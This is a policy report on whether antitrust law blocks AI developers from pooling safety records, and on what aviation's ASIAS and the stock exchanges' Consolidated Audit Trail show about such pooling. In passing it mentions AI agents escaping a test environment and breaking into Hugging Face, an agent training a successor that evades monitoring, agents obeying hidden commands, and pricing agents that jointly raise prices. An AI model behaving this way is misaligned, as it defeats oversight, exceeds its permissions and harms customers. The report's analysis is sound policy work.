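Sharing usage volumes can weaken competition even without any agreement. Suppose B cuts its price per thousand requests from $10 to $8, and the weekly totals the developers share show that A lost only 1% of its traffic. Both now know that price cuts win few customers, so B has less reason to keep its price low and A has less reason to match it.

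Trade secret law is a separate obstacle. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A can share its own secrets under a confidentiality agreement without necessarily losing that protection. But the first seller's lowest price isn't A's to share, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't release A from a promise to keep it confidential.

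### The agencies' guidance

Cybersecurity companies once had the same complaint as AI developers. Some firms hesitated to share details of attacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of this kind. The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it.

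This is a good model for a warning about hidden commands, but a poor one for the price spiral, which has no attacker and leaves no technical trace except the prices. The statement also only described how two agencies intended to enforce the law. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress went further in December 2015, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act declared that exchanging certain cybersecurity information doesn't violate antitrust law.

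The agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Just Security describes as generic but somewhat reassuring. They issued these in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In July 2026 the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a debate over whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance at all. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

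A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but either often takes months, according to Just Security. By the time A and B got permission to compare ordinary records, they would already have deleted them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, partly protects companies that notify the government of a joint venture. But it suits formal contracts better than a call between two researchers who have just found a problem. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

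### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would give AI companies an antitrust exemption similar to the one in the 2015 cybersecurity law. The exemption would apply only to six kinds of risk, listed here with an event that would probably fit each one.

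| The risk that AI could... | Event that would probably fit |
|---|---|
| Be stolen, copied or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese company copies an advanced model through thousands of fake accounts |
| Substantially help to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model helps someone build a biological weapon |
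| Disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or public health or safety | Agents that bid for electricity cause a blackout |
| Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down | Agents escape a test environment, as OpenAI's did before breaking into Hugging Face |
| Improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | An agent trains a successor that evades monitoring |
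| Be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | Hackers plant a hidden weakness in a model that controls a power station |

The price spiral fits none of these, although one could argue that it belongs with the loss of monitoring because neither developer can observe what the two agents do together. Each seller can still watch its agent and switch it off, so the agents haven't escaped anyone's control.

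The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta drafted in June, also included damage to "national economic security" from infrastructure failures. The July bill leaves those words out, so it probably wouldn't cover a case where thousands of buying agents overloaded a payment network and caused only economic damage, though the June version might have.

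Companies could exchange information or help each other with staff, software or data, as long as they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The purpose would still count as exclusive if an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. If A and B spent half of a meeting about stolen models discussing discounts for large customers, that discussion wouldn't be exempt, and they could lose the exemption for the rest of the meeting too.

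A company that received information would have to use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If company A warned company B about a flaw, B would probably need to keep A's confidential details from its own sales staff.

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. This protects against abuse, but companies could be sued even if they met those conditions, so a cautious lawyer might still want to review every exchange.

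**Price and cost information.** The bill's protection for information sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or "exchanges of price or cost information". The bill doesn't specify whose prices, so on a plain reading the grinder's prices are included. A and B's exchange would therefore fall outside the exemption, both because it involves prices and because it involves no covered risk. That wouldn't by itself make the exchange illegal, since ordinary antitrust law would apply, as it does now.

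This exclusion could matter even in a serious emergency. If electricity-bidding agents running on A's and B's models together caused a blackout, the disruption would be a covered risk, but the most useful records would be the agents' bids, which are excluded because they are prices. The bill would protect an exchange of error messages, but investigators comparing the bids would have to rely on existing law or on the operator of the electricity market.

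**Notice of coordinated delays.** A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, again solely to reduce covered risks. They wouldn't need approval, but they would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

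The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The June version would also have let the Justice Department or the FTC act if either found that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, harm to competition alone wouldn't be enough to stop a delay that met the other conditions, which strengthens the case of those who fear a cartel.

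### What became of the bill

Congress doesn't appear to have passed the exemption by early December 2026. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. It isn't clear whether that version remains in the bill. Latta's June amendment also seems to have been meant for the defence bill, but the published text doesn't show whether the House adopted it.

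The defence bill then stalled in the Senate. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debating it, too few votes to proceed, and debate still hadn't begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add rules on chip exports to the final text. If the exemption isn't in that text and doesn't pass separately before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

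Democrats will then control both houses, but the bill has supporters in both parties. Two of its House cosponsors, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, help lead a new caucus on AI safety. Congress has less time to act on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which expires on 11 December unless it is extended. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035.

### Sharing information and agreeing to slow down

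Much of the argument about an exemption concerns slowing AI development, which raises far harder legal questions than sharing information. If A tells B that its new shopping agent obeys hidden commands, each company can decide alone whether to postpone a release. If they agree that neither will release a shopping agent before March, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production.

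Developers can still have good reasons to want a joint delay. Just Security gives the example of model copying. If developer A offers a powerful model only to trusted customers but developer B sells a similar one to everybody, a foreign company can copy B's, so A's restraint achieves little. Developers might also want to give the government more time for testing than the 30 days a recent executive order requested, but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

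A joint record of agents' behaviour requires none of this. A and B could compare the price changes their agents made and still release whatever they liked. They would come closer to breaking competition law if they also shared launch dates, because each could then wait for the other without an explicit agreement.

### Do developers need an exemption?

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. He was concerned about the pace of development, and Miller describes his request as one for a waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on that pace. Amodei argues that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so safety research may not keep up unless several companies slow down together.

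OpenAI began its safety work with Anthropic and Google without an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said companies had often tried to help each other with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This doesn't settle whether Amodei's waiver is needed, since companies can work on safety together without agreeing to slow down.

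FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Large developers can afford to comply with complicated rules that might keep smaller ones out, and an exemption would also let them coordinate. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he also questioned the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

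Ferguson's objection applies more strongly to a joint slowdown than to a warning about a security flaw. But a joint record could also favour large developers if they ran it and left others out. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect small developers that share information but wouldn't require the large ones to include them.

Other current and former officials think existing law is sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that any leading AI developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil reported that none had asked for one and that his department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make their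 own products safe. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws already apply to dangerous or defective AI products.

Her point and Kanter's apply well to a flaw in one company's product, but less well to the price spiral, where there may be no flaw in either agent.

Just Security's essay argues that legal analysis depends so heavily on the facts of each case that companies' lawyers won't let researchers call their counterparts at a competitor. It doesn't claim that most sharing is illegal. The best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify model copying and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Countering it could mean jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which is legally riskier than sharing the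 signs of an attack.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Just Security essay cites off-the-record remarks by developers' employees, but a company that doesn't want to share has an obvious motive to blame the law. The essay acknowledges that rivalry may also play a part, and that its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. Even Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said that legal protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent". His remark appears in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The legal uncertainty also hasn't stopped all sharing about model copying, since Anthropic was already sharing signs of it with other developers.

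Antitrust law also doesn't explain the worst delays of 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face lost three days because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it wouldn't have found out sooner with an antitrust exemption.

An updated version of the 2014 statement would probably remove much of the uncertainty about sharing technical warnings, though not the risk of private lawsuits. A joint slowdown would need much stronger protection. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a slowdown. No developer appears to have asked publicly whether it may compare its agents' records with a competitor's. A specific request to the Justice Department, describing the prices and safeguards involved, would show whether the law is the actual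 obstacle.

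## How have airlines and financial markets pooled records among competitors?

American airlines pool records with their competitors, and so do American stock exchanges. The airlines do this voluntarily, through a safety programme that began in 2007. A regulator ordered the exchanges to do it in 2012, and they took 12 years to finish the system.

### How airlines share flight data

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) with the industry. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs it. The most detailed public account of how it works is a 2013 audit by the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*.

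Airlines send MITRE two main kinds of confidential record. The first is data from flight recorders, which log each flight automatically. The second is written reports in which pilots, mechanics and other staff describe hazards or admit mistakes, under a promise that neither the airline nor the FAA will punish them. By January 2013, ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 of these reports and to flight-recorder data from more than 9 million flights.

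Airlines remove whatever identifies the crew or the company before sending their records. MITRE then combines the records with other sources, such as air traffic surveillance, so that analysts can see what was happening around an aircraft. According to ASIAS, contributors still own their data, and no other contributor can view it directly. An airline can see its own results next to the industry average. If its aircraft get eight terrain warnings per 10,000 flights and the average is three, it knows it has a problem, but it doesn't learn which airline has the fewest.

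In 2013, a board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis of data from ASIAS, the FAA's program for pooling airline safety records. The FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to confidential data, and most of the inspectors who oversee airlines had none. The FAA explained that the airlines' data were never meant for checking up on them. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74% told the auditors that national trends would improve their work. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) looked again, inspectors still weren't getting those trends. Keeping the airlines' trust therefore means that the people with the power to correct a dangerous airline can't use the best data about it.

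ASIAS's principles forbid using the data to punish anyone. The FAA has also finalised an order that generally protects from freedom-of-information requests the information that the industry volunteers to its joint safety teams. The order doesn't protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*.

The number of participating airlines grew from 11 in 2007 to 44 in 2013. By September 2020 there were 41, but they accounted for 99% of airline operations. The business aviation association NBAA (2019) also listed 88 operators of business aircraft, 12 universities and five manufacturers as members.

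The auditors found little sign that airlines were taking the benefits while withholding their own data. In 2013, 39 of the 44 airlines sent pilots' reports, but only 24 sent flight recordings, which covered about 41% of airline flights. The gaps mostly had practical causes. Some older aircraft lacked the equipment, and one airline lost 25% to 40% of its recordings because it didn't have enough staff to download them.

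### What the pooled data revealed, and what nobody acted on

One of the programme's first studies examined a rise in false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California. If one airline's crews get 20 such warnings in a month on the approach to an airport, the airline might blame its pilots or equipment. But if ten airlines get the same warnings there, the cause is more likely to be the route or the warning system's settings. Analysts used the findings to locate other places with many warnings, and the FAA developed a measure to reduce them. The auditors don't report whether any airline had already worked this out alone, so the case is good evidence that pooling helps locate a problem but weaker evidence that it reveals an unknown one.

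It was also one of few such results. Between 2007 and 2013, a joint government and industry team identified 76 safety measures, and ASIAS's confidential data led to five of those that followed.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. That March, FlightGlobal reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had found 15,214 cases of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the numbers came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time".

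*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that ASIAS supplied the first estimates of these encounters. Later estimates conflicted with them, and the NTSB had to form a group to establish which data existed, who could see them and how people had used them before the accident. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA hadn't sufficiently analysed the available data and had failed to act on warnings from its own controllers. OpenAI had a similar experience before the Hugging Face intrusion. Pooling the records made a pattern visible, but someone still had to look for it and have the authority to respond.

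Better analysis might not have prevented the collision. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, lists several problems besides the lack of data sharing and analysis, including the design of the helicopter routes, the controller's workload and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

The two aircraft also belonged to different kinds of operator. The Army took little part in safety reporting systems and had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. In 2013, the DOT's auditors had pointed out that airliners, business jets and helicopters often cross paths around New York, but almost no operators except airlines were sending data to ASIAS. A pool of the leading AI developers' records would have the same gap if one of the agents in a transaction ran on a model from outside the group.

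### Why the Flash Crash took months to reconstruct

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later. Shares traded on many exchanges and other venues, and nobody had a combined record of all the orders.

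The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators had at the time. Brokers answered requests for trading data on "blue sheets", which were once printed on blue paper and have been electronic since the late 1980s. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 had led to two separate audit trails, one for shares and one for options. Joining these sources was slow and prone to error. Analysts had to convert the records to one format and then match them using key fields, which are details that appear in both records and show that they belong together. Some sources shared no key field, or recorded it too coarsely to match.

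Suppose a broker's log lists order 17, for 1,000 shares, sent to an exchange at 14:45. The exchange's log lists order 803, also for 1,000 shares, at 14:45. If several brokers sent orders of that size in the same minute, and no log includes another firm's order number, investigators can't be sure which records match. They would have the same trouble matching records in two AI developers' logs.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

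The SEC's remedy was Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) together. The SEC proposed the rule less than three weeks after the crash, but building the system took much longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the rule |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
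| April 2020 | The SEC lets brokers start reporting in five phases |
| September 2021 | FINRA retires its older audit trail for shares |
| July 2024 | The exchanges declare the CAT fully implemented |

Brokers and exchanges report every stage of an order: its arrival, each transfer between firms, any change or cancellation, and the trade. Each firm gives the order its own identifier. The central system joins these identifiers into a chain and gives the chain one number. In the example, the broker would report sending order 17, the exchange would report receiving it as order 803, and the CAT would link the two. No firm needs to see another firm's records, and a missing or contradictory report leaves a break in the chain that the operator can investigate.

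The exchanges planned for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to take in about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion, more than ten times as many. The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year to run, but its budget was over $248 million for 2025 and is about $156 million for 2026. The 2026 budget works out to roughly a dollar for every million records at the 2024 volume. Disputes over who should pay have led to lawsuits. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the cost, and a challenge to the funding followed in March 2026.

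The CAT's original design included customers' names, addresses and social security numbers, which would have created a single database of Americans' investments. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names and addresses. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they already had.

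Investigators can still follow one customer across several brokers, because the system generates a code for each customer. They have to ask the broker for the name behind a code, so regulators must keep the old electronic blue sheets running.

The CAT's future is uncertain. Another lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require it at all, and in April 2026 the SEC began a comprehensive review of the CAT's scope, cost, security and effect on privacy.

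The Consolidated Audit Trail covers shares and options but not futures, so it still wouldn't give regulators a complete record of another Flash Crash. Their joint report on the 2010 crash traced much of the early selling to stock-index futures, which trade on a separate market overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

### Free-riding in cyber-security

Banks, electricity companies and other businesses run centres where members warn each other about computer attacks. These centres depend on members doing work that mainly helps others. Suppose a centre has 20 members. Writing up an attack costs a member $5,000 in staff time and legal review, and the warning saves each of the other 19 members $1,000. If everyone sends one warning a year, each member spends $5,000 and gains $19,000. But a member that sends no warnings still gains $19,000 and spends nothing.

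The American government runs an automated exchange of attack indicators, such as the addresses of hostile computers. In a 2020 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the quality of the shared information had improved little, and blamed this partly on how few participants contributed any indicators. Companies had had legal protection for sharing such information since 2015, so removing the legal risk wasn't enough to make them share it.

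A centre could admit only members that contribute reports, but a company could then meet its quota with worthless ones. If each of the other 19 members spends half an hour reading a worthless report, it wastes more than a day's work in total. The Frontier Model Forum keeps its agreement narrow partly to avoid such reports.

### What makes companies contribute honestly

The airlines have a better form of reciprocity. An airline must send in its recordings to compare its flights with the industry's, so it benefits from contributing even if nobody else reads what it sends. AI developers could easily copy this. For example, a developer that submitted the rate of successful prompt injections against its agents would learn whether they were easier to trick than average.

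Protection from punishment seems to matter most for written reports, because without it a pilot who admits a mistake takes a risk for everyone else's benefit. But the protection needs limits. If an AI developer could put any incident beyond the reach of regulators by sharing it with competitors, it could use the system to hide negligence. The FAA's exclusions for falsification and recklessness are a sensible model, and a developer should still have to tell the victims of a break-in.

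A neutral operator makes it easier for competitors to hand over data. MITRE doesn't run an airline, and its agreements with the airlines limit how it may use their data. But neutrality gives MITRE no power over the airlines, so when one sends faulty recordings, MITRE can only ask it to do better.

None of these arrangements guarantees that a report is true. MITRE treats voluntary reports as signs of a possible risk and compares them with data that isn't submitted voluntarily, since staff don't report everything and serious events are rare. The CAT's operator can compare two firms' accounts of the same order. Both checks rely on a second record, which would also be available for AI agents if a marketplace or another developer had logged the same event.

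Stock exchanges compete with one another, and both the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and the separate audit trails that came before it began with legal orders. The SEC's experience suggests that a regulator can compel reluctant companies to share data but should expect delays, rising costs and lawsuits.

### Would this work for AI developers?

Because there are few leading AI developers, rules are easier to negotiate, but it is harder to hide who sent each report. Suppose only developers A and B report how often their agents obey hidden commands, and the operator publishes an average of 4%. A knows its own rate is 2%, so it can work out that B's is 6%. An airline that did the same calculation in 2013 would have learned only the average of 43 competitors. Removing company names protects an airline much better than it would protect an AI developer, and a useful warning often has to name the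 model anyway. Developers would need to rely more than airlines do on rules about how recipients may use a report.

AI developers could start pooling records without a common format. Airlines also sorted their reports into inconsistent categories, and MITRE translated them into a shared scheme, partly with automatic classification. ASIAS produced studies before this work was finished. But translation can't link different companies' records of the same event if those records lack a shared identifier.

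Developers would also have to agree on how to count. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no settled rule for whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If developer A reports 500 failures with the same cause as one incident and developer B reports them as 500, averaging the two counts is meaningless. They also note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which mature high-risk industries routinely collect to detect danger.

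Private text is a more serious difficulty, because an agent's log can contain almost anything a customer or a stranger has written. A flight recorder doesn't contain a passenger's medical history, and airline staff write their reports knowing that safety analysts will read them. Still, the CAT's history suggests that much of the personal information may not need to go into the shared record. This supports giving a central body only a short index of events, with a code for each customer, and leaving the text with the developers until investigators have a reason to ask for it.

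The speed of change is the hardest problem. In 2009, the FAA promised to give inspectors national trends from staff reports by the end of 2010, then postponed this to December 2015. Late trends can still be useful when airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months. At one replacement every six months, they would go through 28 generations in the 14 years between the SEC's first proposal and the finished CAT. A joint record should therefore describe things that stay the same when the model changes, such as a message, a payment or a new price. Its operator should start with a few fields that companies can send now.

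The aviation model also depends on a shared motive to prevent crashes, since no airline profits from one and a single crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline. AI developers have a similar motive for only some problems, such as hidden commands and agents that break into other companies' systems. A voluntary pool with a neutral operator could work well for those problems.

The price spiral in the coffee grinder example is different because the sellers earn more and the shoppers don't know they are losing, so the stock market is the better model here. The exchanges' own rules require brokers to report to the CAT, and a marketplace could similarly require sellers to declare which agent and model version changed each price. The marketplace already has the prices, so it would have little extra to record. But the exchanges built a common audit trail only after the SEC ordered them to,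 and a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has even less reason to start without an order.
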